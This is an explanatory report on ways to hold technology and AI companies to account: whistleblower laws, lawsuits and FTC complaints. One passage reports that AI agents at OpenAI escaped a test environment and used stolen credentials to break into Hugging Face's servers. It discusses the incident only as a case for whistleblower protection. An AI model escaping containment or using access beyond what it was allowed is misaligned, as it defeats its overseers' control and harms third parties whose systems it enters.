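Insiders may keep quiet because speaking would cost them money. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

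Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to cancel former employees' equity. Vox then published company documents, signed by him, that gave OpenAI the power to take the equity back. Within a week of the original report, and without any regulator intervening, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company. The exceptions were those whom the company had also promised not to criticise. OpenAI depended on researchers who could easily work elsewhere, which probably gave the story more influence than it would have had at a company with less sought-after staff.

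In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about AI. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them because those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

### Which disclosures the law protects

The European Union and California now protect some AI whistleblowers, but Congress has not passed a comparable federal law.

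| | EU whistleblower directive | California law, including SB 53 | Federal bill (not yet law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting illegal conduct | Protected for breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act | Protected for all employees | Protected |
| Reporting lawful but dangerous conduct | Mostly not protected | Protected only for staff who handle serious safety risks, and only if the danger is catastrophic | Protected if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
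| Contractors | Protected | Not protected | Protected in the defence-bill version |
| Going to the press | Protected in limited circumstances | Not expressly protected | Not protected |

The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. Koivula and Koch, in a guide for potential whistleblowers, explain that the directive protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including job applicants, suppliers and former staff. Whistleblowers only need reasonable cause to believe what they report. If their employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than the report.

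Whistleblowers can report within the company or go straight to the authorities. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models, promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Since August, the office has also had formal powers to investigate companies and enforce those rules. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) says it is hard to predict how the office will use these powers, but notes that it prefers to discuss technical compliance with the company first.

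The directive protects people who go public after reporting a breach to the authorities, if nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects whistleblowers who go public at once if they reasonably believe that the danger is imminent, or that the authorities would fail to act or expose them to retaliation. Separate national laws may protect sources who speak directly to the press.

The directive excludes some national security matters, and Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether it covers risks from AI systems that a company uses only internally. All 27 member states have now passed laws to implement the directive, but these laws are uneven and none fully complies with it, according to Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

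California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the state's first law to protect employees who warn about AI risks that break no law, but it covers only some of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee can report that a developer has broken the law, for example by violating its own published safety framework. Only people responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of serious incidents can report a danger that breaks no law. The danger must also be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must come from one of certain causes, such as help with making a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late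 amendments.

SB 53 protects these employees when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to deal with the problem. The law, as published by FindLaw, also forbids contracts that prevent such reports, so a developer could not use an exit agreement like OpenAI's to block them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and share the complaints with their directors every quarter. But the state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, which LawAI considers far too little to deter one with revenue above $500 million. Employees can also sue, which is probably a greater threat than the fine.

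Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Sayidali and colleagues, one of whom founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, consider it the strongest of the current proposals because it would cover substantial dangers that fall short of California's threshold for catastrophic risk. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The amendment still has to be included in the final text.

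Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years, which might include SB 53, depending on the wording.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing federal law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government. SB 53 would have protected the employee only if they worked on serious safety risks and reasonably expected a catastrophe, or if OpenAI was already breaking the law. The federal bill would have required only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific.

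### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

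The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI gave him no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The researchers also warned in the letter that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was discouraging other staff from disagreeing openly.

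OpenAI may have had a legitimate complaint, since a company that admits outside evaluators still has to control what information they share. But it has not said what information the researchers mishandled, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. Its vague account also leaves employees unsure what they may tell an evaluator, which could make the new inspections at OpenAI less useful.

SB 53 may not help the three even if their account is accurate, because it does not protect reports to private outside evaluators such as METR. The three would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI was punishing them for warnings they had given to managers. Once an employee proves that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company has to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

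Retaliation is often hard to prove. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the decision. Employers rarely write down that they are retaliating, so these cases tend to depend on timing and on how the company treated other employees.

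### Tracing reporters' sources

People who leak government secrets risk prison. The Justice Department charged Snowden under the Espionage Act of 1917, and he has lived in Russia since 2013. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years for leaking a report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. A reporter's efforts to authenticate a document can expose its source. The Intercept showed the government a copy of Winner's document to check that it was real. Officials saw that someone had printed it and found that, of the six people who had done so, only Winner had emailed the outlet from her work computer.

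The US government has become more willing to search journalists' records to find their sources. In April 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a policy that had barred prosecutors from seizing those records in most leak investigations. On 14 January 2026, FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter who covered the federal workforce, and took her phone and two laptops. They were investigating a contractor accused of mishandling classified documents and told Natanson she was not a target.

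Natanson had recently written about hearing from more than 1,000 current and former government employees, so the devices could identify many people with no connection to the case. In February, a magistrate judge ruled that the court, not the government, would examine the devices. He also criticised prosecutors for not mentioning a 1980 law that restricts searches of journalists' materials. His ruling limits what investigators can see, but it can't reassure sources who have already decided that contacting a reporter is too dangerous.

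Most states have laws that help reporters protect their sources, but these do not bind federal prosecutors. The House passed a federal version, the PRESS Act, in January 2024, but the Senate did not pass it. Encrypted messages and anonymous submission systems offer some protection, though they don't help if the source's employer has recorded who opened the file.

### When secrecy is justified

The government has a stronger case against leaks of surveillance methods than against publishing court rulings about them, because officials can't black out sensitive passages before a leak. Snowden took far more than evidence of domestic phone surveillance. In 2016, the House Intelligence Committee said he had taken about 1.5 million documents, most of them about military and intelligence programmes with no bearing on Americans' privacy. Unelected leakers decide what to take, usually without knowing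 all the possible consequences of releasing it.

This argument is weaker for the phone programme itself. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Members of the congressional intelligence committees had known about the programme for years, and some objected. As with the earlier warrantless wiretapping, they could not tell the public why, which limited the usefulness of reporting concerns to them through official channels.

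Companies have some legitimate secrets, such as unreleased designs, and their staff may discuss problems more honestly if they don't expect their messages to be published. These concerns would justify removing technical details from a leaked document, but are a poor reason to hide a rule that lets a chatbot flirt with children.

The EU's whistleblower directive is meant to separate these cases by letting a whistleblower reveal a trade secret if this is necessary to expose a breach and serves the public interest. The American Espionage Act contains no such test, and judges have generally not let defendants argue that a leak served the public. If Snowden stood trial, the jury would probably not get to weigh the illegal programme he exposed against the harm his other disclosures may have done.

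## Lawsuits and the evidence they need

Discovery lets plaintiffs get a company's internal documents without waiting for a leak, and question its managers under oath. But plaintiffs need some evidence of their own to reach that stage, and a judge may dismiss the case before then for reasons unrelated to whether the company caused harm.

### The stages of a lawsuit

In a US federal court, plaintiffs first need standing, which the challengers in *Clapper v. Amnesty* lacked because they could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) added a limit that affects people mislabelled by a computer system. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an alert that flagged customers whose first and last names matched someone on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. A car dealer refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez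 because of the alert, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of them could claim damages for the false alert, because TransUnion had sent their reports to a business. The other 6,332 had the same alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it.

An outside test that finds wrong scores for thousands of people therefore does not by itself give them a claim for damages in federal court. Their lawyers also have to find out whose scores were used, and often only the company knows. The ruling still lets people who face imminent harm ask a federal court to prevent it, and state courts apply their own rules on standing.

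Advocacy groups can sometimes sue in their own name. In 1982, the Supreme Court let a fair-housing group sue a property company whose discrimination had disrupted the group's counselling work. But in 2024, it held that medical associations could not establish standing to sue merely by spending money to oppose a drug's approval, so paying for an investigation is probably not enough either.

Plaintiffs also need a law that forbids the conduct and lets private parties enforce it. The Fair Housing Act, for example, bans discriminatory housing advertisements and lets the people affected sue. The main federal law against deceptive business practices can also apply to a technology company, but only the Federal Trade Commission can enforce it.

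The company will usually ask the judge to dismiss the case at once. At this stage, the judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The claims must be specific enough to be plausible, but the plaintiffs usually can't use discovery yet to supply the detail, so outside tests, public records and leaked documents are especially valuable.

Even a well-supported claim can fail because the plaintiff accepted terms that send disputes to private arbitration, or because the law gives the company immunity. For online services, the main immunity is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied.

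If the case survives, discovery begins. A company may object that its code is a trade secret, but judges can order it to show the code to the plaintiffs' lawyers and experts, who must keep it confidential. The experts work out what the system does and whether it caused the harm. Most cases settle before trial. A settlement binds only the parties and sets no precedent, and someone has to check that the company keeps its promises.

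### Facebook's housing advertisements

The plaintiffs who challenged Facebook's housing advertisements could gather strong evidence before they sued, because anyone can buy an advertisement. In October 2016, ProPublica reporters bought one in Facebook's housing categories that targeted people looking for a home and excluded everyone to whom Facebook had assigned an African-American, Asian-American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved it within 15 minutes.

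Facebook replied that an affinity was not a race, since it was based on the pages and posts a person had liked. It also said advertisers had good reasons to exclude groups, such as comparing an English campaign with a Spanish one. The test also had a weakness because the advertisement, as ProPublica clarified, was not for housing itself, so Facebook had not approved an offer of a home that excluded people by race.

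Users filed two lawsuits in California the next month, and in February 2017 Facebook promised to crack down on discriminatory housing advertisements. ProPublica tested the promise that November by buying dozens of advertisements for rental housing, which removed the weakness in its first test. It asked Facebook not to show them to groups including Black people, Jews and people interested in wheelchair ramps. ProPublica reported that Facebook approved every advertisement, all but one within three minutes. The retest was probably more damaging than the original because Facebook could no longer say it had been unaware of the problem.

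Diane Houk, a lawyer for the National Fair Housing Alliance, told ProPublica that fair-housing groups also learned of the practice from the 2016 story, and that a person who never sees an advertisement "has no way to know" about the exclusion. The alliance and three local groups then set up fake housing companies and repeated the test. This gave them evidence that their own staff could testify about, so they did not have to rely on reporters. Facebook had blocked exclusions by race by then, but the groups could still exclude "soccer moms" and people interested in disabled parking permits or in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. They sued Facebook in New York in March 2018. The ACLU and a trade union, the Communications Workers of America, challenged job advertisements that women or older workers could not see.

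Facebook's main defence was Section 230. In the California case, the company argued that advertisers alone were responsible for the content and targeting of their advertisements. The plaintiffs could answer that Facebook had written the exclusion menu itself, and in August 2018 the Justice Department sided with the housing groups on this point. The parties settled before a court decided the question.

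The settlement came on 19 March 2019 and covered five legal actions. The talks had lasted more than 18 months, according to Speed Matters' *Facebook agrees to sweeping reforms to curb discriminatory ad targeting practices* (2019), published on the union's website. Facebook paid nearly $5 million in all, according to Axios' *ACLU reaches settlement with Facebook over discriminatory ads* (2019). The reforms were more important than the money, and the ACLU's *Summary of Settlements Between Civil Rights Advocates and Facebook* (2019) lists them. Facebook agreed to move housing, job and credit advertisements to a separate portal where advertisers could not select people by age, gender or postcode, to let anyone search all current housing advertisements, and to let the plaintiffs test the new system. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Facebook Settlement* (2019) announced that the alliance and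 its partners would run such tests.

These reforms mostly restricted what advertisers could choose. Facebook's software still decided which eligible users would see an advertisement, based partly on who seemed likely to respond. ProPublica, Northeastern University researchers and the non-profit Upturn tested the new portal and found that the audience could still be skewed by race or gender. According to ProPublica, the share of women who saw an advertisement for a janitor's job depended partly on how Facebook's software interpreted its picture and text.

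The federal housing department charged Facebook over both targeting and delivery nine days after the 2019 settlement. The case passed to the Justice Department, which sued and settled on the same day, 21 June 2022. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the company, by then called Meta, denied wrongdoing and agreed to pay $115,054, the legal maximum. It also agreed to stop using a tool that found new audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers. In addition, it agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the audience for a housing advertisement more like the population eligible to see it.

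VRS works by changing the bids that Meta makes on an advertiser's behalf when advertisements compete for space on a user's screen. It compares each group's share of the times Meta displayed the advertisement with the share the group would be expected to get, based on all the advertisements that eligible users had seen in the previous 30 days. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs:

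variance = ½ × Σ |expected share − actual share|

Suppose men and women should each get 50% of the displays, but men get 40% and women 60%. The variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%, so Meta would have to move a tenth of all displays from women to men. Meta had to keep the variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing advertisements displayed at least 1,000 times, and the variance by estimated race to 10% or less for 81% of them.

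Imana, Shen and colleagues tested VRS without Meta's help in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They ran pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one of each pair as housing to switch VRS on. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. But across all the tests, advertisements with VRS reached about 10% fewer people, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. The researchers got better results by dividing an advertiser's budget between groups, so the extra cost was not inevitable.

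The researchers had to estimate the expected shares from the results of the advertisements that used VRS, which probably makes the system look somewhat more accurate than it was. Their finding about jobs and credit is more worrying, although it rests on a single advertisement for a hair product. Meta had voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit advertisements, but when the researchers labelled theirs as either type, the variance stayed above 10%. Meta seems to have applied the system strictly only where a court could enforce it.

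Even for housing, the agreement's targets were loose. They counted displays instead of people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as equal. They also gave every advertisement the same weight. Meta could have exempted the largest 19% of advertisements and still met its target for race. In a sample of political advertisements that Imana and colleagues used as a stand-in, the largest 19% received 79% of displays. The researchers did not find that Meta had exploited either gap. VRS also covered only sex and race, and Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, criticises it for ignoring disability and national origin.

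The official reviewer was poorly placed to notice such problems. Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse checked the calculations using totals that Meta supplied. In one report, Guidehouse said it had created artificial data to supplement its analysis because more detailed figures were not available.

Meta's obligations under the agreement ended on 27 June 2026, so no court order now requires it to keep using VRS. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government could bring a new case over later conduct. A new case seems unlikely at present, because in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group without intent to discriminate. Part of the 2022 complaint relied on that theory. The U.S. Department of Justice's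 *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025) was last updated in January 2025, some 17 months before the term ended. Outsiders could still check whether Meta has kept VRS by repeating the paired test.

### What decided four other cases

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the plaintiffs won because they obtained the formula that Idaho used to set their care budgets. The state's Medicaid programme had cut the budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities without explaining how it calculated them. The ACLU of Idaho sued in 2012. The state called the formula a trade secret, but the court ordered the state to disclose it, and it turned out to be a spreadsheet. Experts found that the state had built it from unreliable data after discarding about two-thirds of the original records. In March 2016, a federal judge ruled that the formula was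 so arbitrary that it violated the constitutional right to due process.

The settlement, approved in 2017, covered about 4,000 people and required the state to develop a better formula. Lawyers and outside experts had spent five years challenging one small state's spreadsheet, and few of the people whose care was cut could have paid for that work themselves. A similar dispute in Arkansas took about three years. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) recounts that nobody in the state could explain to one recipient why an algorithm had reduced their hours of care. A state court struck the system down because Arkansas had not given the public proper notice before adopting it, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove that the algorithm was inaccurate.

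Eric Loomis lost his challenge to COMPAS in Wisconsin without seeing the formula. A judge had mentioned his high scores when sentencing him to six years in prison, and Loomis argued that he could not contest a score whose calculation was secret. The state's highest court said he could check the questionnaire answers and criminal record that went into it. The court also found that the judge would have imposed the same sentence for other reasons, whereas the formula in Idaho had largely determined people's budgets. Loomis was also appealing a criminal sentence, and a defendant doing that has much less power than a civil plaintiff to demand documents from an outside company.

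Loomis had to show that a secret score had harmed him, but in a Dutch case secrecy counted against the government. The Dutch government had used a system called SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods to combine records on matters such as tax, benefits and housing, and to flag people who might be committing fraud. Civil society groups challenged the law behind it, and Dutch rules let them sue in the public interest without finding someone whom SyRI had wrongly flagged. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had to justify the intrusion, but it refused to disclose the risk model, so the judges could not verify its account of SyRI.

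The challengers in *ACLU v. Clearview AI* did not need to show how the software worked. Clearview had copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face search engine, which *The New York Times* exposed in January 2020. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get a person's consent before collecting a faceprint, a digital measurement of the face. People can sue over a violation without proving any further harm. In May 2020, the ACLU sued on behalf of groups including survivors of domestic violence. It filed the case in state court, where the federal limits on standing did not apply.

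Clearview settled in May 2022 after failing to get the case dismissed. It agreed not to give most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its database, and not to serve Illinois state and local agencies for five years. Police outside Illinois could keep using the database. The statute was decisive because it made collecting faceprints without consent a violation, whether or not the software was accurate.

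### Does access to evidence win cases?

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) examined 168 challenges to algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), compared with one of 11 (9%) for those without access. The one success without access came when public outcry led California to reverse mass lockouts from its unemployment system. Detailed explanations from the organisation being challenged did not seem to help, as all four challengers who received one but no evidence lost.

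Stewart does not claim that access caused the difference. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and companies tend to settle when discovery goes badly for them, so the challengers with access probably had stronger cases to begin with. The definition of partial access adds to the problem. In borderline cases, Stewart counted challengers as having it if they could make a specific, testable claim about the system, which is also a sign of a strong case.

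The group without access is tiny, and the paper counts it inconsistently. The main results give ten losses, another table gives 12, and the full list of cases contains 13. Stewart discusses three cases as failures despite access but lists them as having none, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Using 13 losses would lower the success rate only slightly, to 7%. The reasons for the losses matter more than the exact number. In three of the 13, companies enforced arbitration clauses, and two were complaints on which the Federal Trade Commission took no action. None of these five losses resulted from a judge finding the evidence insufficient.

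Stewart classified all the cases alone. Repeating 50 of the classifications two weeks later gave the same answer on access 94% of the time, but a single coder can make the same mistake twice. Stewart classified SyRI as a case with full access, although the government never disclosed the risk model. Moving it to the group without access would give those challengers a second success and raise their success rate to between 13% and 17%, depending on which count of losses is right.

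Stewart's classification of six cases against online platforms is also doubtful. Stewart describes them as having had full access to evidence and failing because of Section 230. But courts dismissed all six before discovery, after assuming that the plaintiffs' claims about the algorithms were true. In two of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Supreme Court did not rely on Section 230. It held in *Taamneh* that the plaintiffs had not alleged facts showing that Twitter knowingly helped a terrorist attack, and it declined to consider Section 230 in *Gonzalez* because that complaint had much the same weakness. In the other four, Section 230 ended the case before the plaintiffs could get the platforms' documents.

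The study cannot show how much a given case would gain from more evidence. But of the 101 successful challengers with access, 56 had only partial access, often to a system's outputs, overall patterns or documents from a records request. This is good evidence that plaintiffs can win without seeing a company's code, and it fits what happened with Facebook's housing advertisements.

Stewart proposes letting people gather such evidence without suing. If an algorithm rejected someone for a job or loan, that person could resubmit the application up to 50 times with changed details, such as a different graduation year, to see whether the result changed. The company would not have to reveal its code. Because the company might make the system behave better during these tests than in real decisions, Stewart also wants regulators to run unannounced checks.

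### What discovery has revealed, and what stays sealed

The lawsuits over children's use of social media reached discovery partly because the plaintiffs got around Section 230 by challenging the design of the products and the companies' own statements, not just what users had posted. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in Oakland, California, who oversees many of these cases, dismissed some of the design claims in 2023 but let others proceed, including those about weak parental controls and age checks.

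A brief that school districts filed in those proceedings became public in November 2025. It described Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in 2020. According to the brief, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and Meta then ended the work without publishing the results. Meta said it stopped because the method was flawed. Participants knew they had given up Facebook, so their expectations could have affected their answers. The study is still better evidence of cause than the survey slide that Frances Haugen leaked, because it tested how people felt after they changed their behaviour. But the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote in the brief, and they had an incentive to choose the most damaging ones.

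Meta settled with the states on 26 August 2026, while their case was on trial in Oakland. *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026) cites court records showing that the deal covered 47 states and required new child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (Deese, 2026) puts the maximum payment at $17.1 billion rather than $16.8 billion, and *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) counts 52 attorneys general. The numbers of states may differ because some had sued in their own courts. Under either estimate, Meta agreed to pay far more than it had over housing advertisements, but the settlement ended the trial without a verdict on whether Meta's designs were unlawful.

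A settlement can also keep evidence from the public. Companies usually hand over documents under a protective order, which forbids the other side from sharing anything marked confidential. The public generally has a right to see what the parties file with the court in support of their arguments, and news organisations can ask a judge to unseal filings that are sealed. Most documents are never filed, and if the case settles early, the plaintiffs' lawyers may have to return or destroy them.

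The first prominent lawsuits over chatbots and suicide were settled before trial. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, declining at that stage to accept the companies' argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Other parents and regulators learned much less about what the companies had known than they might have from a trial.

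Parties rarely need a court's approval to keep a settlement secret. They usually don't file the agreement with the court, so they can keep it confidential by contract. A 2004 study by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, found sealed settlement agreements in fewer than one in 200 federal civil cases.

A confidential settlement can be the best result for the people who sued, because families may want privacy and a company may pay more to avoid publicity. An advocacy group that wants to change an industry may prefer a public result, but its lawyers must follow their client's wishes. Some groups therefore represent clients who agree from the start to seek one. The plaintiffs who settled with Facebook in 2019 published the main terms and kept the right to test the platform, so people outside the case could judge whether the reforms had worked.

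## Complaints to regulators

A group with no injured client can still complain to a regulator. In the United States, complaints about technology companies mostly go to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Only the FTC can enforce the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, but anyone can ask it to act, even without standing to sue.

### How a complaint works

Like the first filing in a lawsuit, a complaint sets out what the company did, which law that broke, the evidence and the remedy the group wants. The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Deception is usually easier for outsiders to show, because they can compare a company's public promise with its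 conduct without measuring harm.

Unlike the group that files a complaint, the FTC can demand documents and sworn testimony, but it doesn't have to investigate or even reply. Its investigations are usually confidential, so the group may wait years without knowing whether one exists. If the commissioners vote to bring a case, the company often settles by accepting a consent order.

EPIC's November 2019 complaint to the FTC about HireVue shows how a group builds a legal theory. HireVue sold software that assessed job applicants from video interviews, and it told applicants that it did not "use facial recognition technology or track facial features for identity recognition purposes". According to a copy of its argument in the AI Incident Database, EPIC relied on the FTC's own definition of facial recognition, which included software that predicts expressions or emotions from a face. EPIC argued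 that HireVue's software met this definition, so the denial was deceptive. HireVue could have answered that it had only denied identifying people. EPIC's *In re HireVue* also accuses the company of falling short of international principles for AI, but the FTC has no power to enforce those directly.

The FTC announced no case, but in January 2021 HireVue said it would stop analysing faces. EPIC (2021) noted that the company had acknowledged the public outcry. HireVue made the announcement alongside the results of an audit it had commissioned from ORCAA, a consultancy founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, so the audit, rather than outside pressure, may explain the change.

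HireVue said it had dropped facial analysis from new assessments in early 2020, before ORCAA reported on its audit, which suggests that the audit didn't prompt the change. The company said its own research had shown that analysing applicants' faces added little to analysing their words. The change came a few months after EPIC's complaint, but also just after an Illinois law on AI video interviews took effect. The complaint probably helped but wasn't decisive, since a company can easily give up a feature that adds little and attracts criticism. HireVue continued to use software to assess what applicants said.

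### Facebook, from complaint to penalty

EPIC's complaint about Facebook took almost ten years to lead to a penalty. In late 2009, Facebook changed its privacy settings and began treating names, profile photographs, gender and other details as public. Users had to go through a "transition tool" before they could get back into their accounts. EPIC and nine other organisations complained to the FTC on 17 December. They argued that forcing users to disclose this information was unfair, and that Facebook's policies on outside app developers were deceptive.

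The evidence was already public. *EPIC Defends Privacy of Facebook Users* (Rodriguez, 2009) cites protests by users and a comment from Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, who felt that Facebook was trying to trick him into loosening his privacy settings. The FTC may also have known about the changes already, since Facebook said it had discussed them with the agency beforehand (Associated Press, *Privacy watchdog files complaint against Facebook*, 2009). EPIC's main contribution was therefore the argument that the changes were illegal.

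In January 2010, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau wrote that the complaint raised issues "of particular interest", but the agency would not say whether it was investigating, EPIC (2010) reported. The FTC published its charges and a proposed consent order in November 2011. EPIC's *FTC Facebook Settlement* recounts that the charges covered the 2009 changes and the apps, which could access nearly all of a user's data even though Facebook had said they would get only what they needed. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices. It also required Facebook to get users' consent before overriding their privacy choices, and to commission an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. EPIC also wanted Facebook to restore the old settings and publish the assessments, but the FTC finalised the order in August 2012 without these additions.

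The order carried no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first unfair or deceptive act. But a company that broke an FTC order could owe up to $42,530 for each violation by 2019. Wilson (2019), in *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, asked Congress to allow penalties for first privacy violations as well.

For six years, the FTC took no action under the order. According to EPIC's *In re Facebook*, the agency had accumulated about 26,000 complaints against the company by early 2019, though the government later told a court that the vast majority did not concern privacy. EPIC used a public records request to obtain part of the 2017 assessment, in which the accounting firm PwC judged that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough.

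By then, Facebook had lost control of data on up to 87 million people. Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic, had built a personality quiz that about 300,000 Facebook users took, and the app also collected data about their friends. Kogan's company passed data on about 30 million American voters to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica and its parent, SCL. *The Guardian* reported on the arrangement in December 2015, with little effect. In March 2018, *The Observer* and *The New York Times* published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee, and the FTC opened an investigation within days.

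The investigation returned to the apps in EPIC's original complaint. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had told users they could limit who saw their information, but let apps used by their friends collect it. Four months after the 2012 order became final, Facebook removed a warning about this from its main privacy page. In 2014, it announced that it would end the practice, but it let existing apps continue for another year. The FTC alleged that Facebook did not fully stop until at least June 2018.

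Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere. The government put this at $5.56 per violation, implying about 900 million violations. Without the 2012 order, the FTC could have asked a court to make Facebook give up its illegal gains, but it could not have sought a civil penalty for misleading users about their friends' apps. In 2021, the Supreme Court ended the FTC's power to get money through such lawsuits, which makes an existing order even more valuable.

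EPIC argues that the FTC could have prevented the Cambridge Analytica scandal by enforcing the order. This is plausible because Facebook removed the warning from a public page more than a year before Kogan sold the data. But the FTC took a year to investigate Facebook even after the scandal, so an earlier case might not have finished in time.

### Objections to the settlement

The commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019), Chopra objected that the settlement did not change the advertising business that had given Facebook a reason to break the first order. The new order required the company to review and document the privacy risks of each new product, but mostly let Facebook decide which risks were acceptable. Chopra compared this to telling carmakers to write down the pros and cons of seatbelts rather than to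 install them.

He also thought the penalty was too low, because the majority had cited no estimate of what Facebook gained from breaking the law. The settlement released the company's officers and directors from liability, although the majority had not cited any sworn testimony from Mark Zuckerberg. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenter, wanted to sue both Facebook and Zuckerberg. MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court* points out that Facebook's share price rose when news of the fine leaked.

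The majority had reasonable grounds for settling. The penalty was nearly a quarter of Facebook's 2018 profit after tax, and the government suggested in court that it was unlikely to win more at trial. Zuckerberg would have to certify every three months that the company was complying, and could face personal penalties for a false certificate. Wilson argued that an action to enforce an order was the wrong way to set rules for a whole industry, and that Congress should decide what data companies may collect.

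EPIC called the settlement "too little, too late" and asked the court to let it join the case. It objected that the deal released Facebook from the claims in thousands of complaints that the FTC had never resolved. The judge refused to let EPIC join and approved the settlement in April 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning", but said he had to defer to the government's decision on how to enforce the law.

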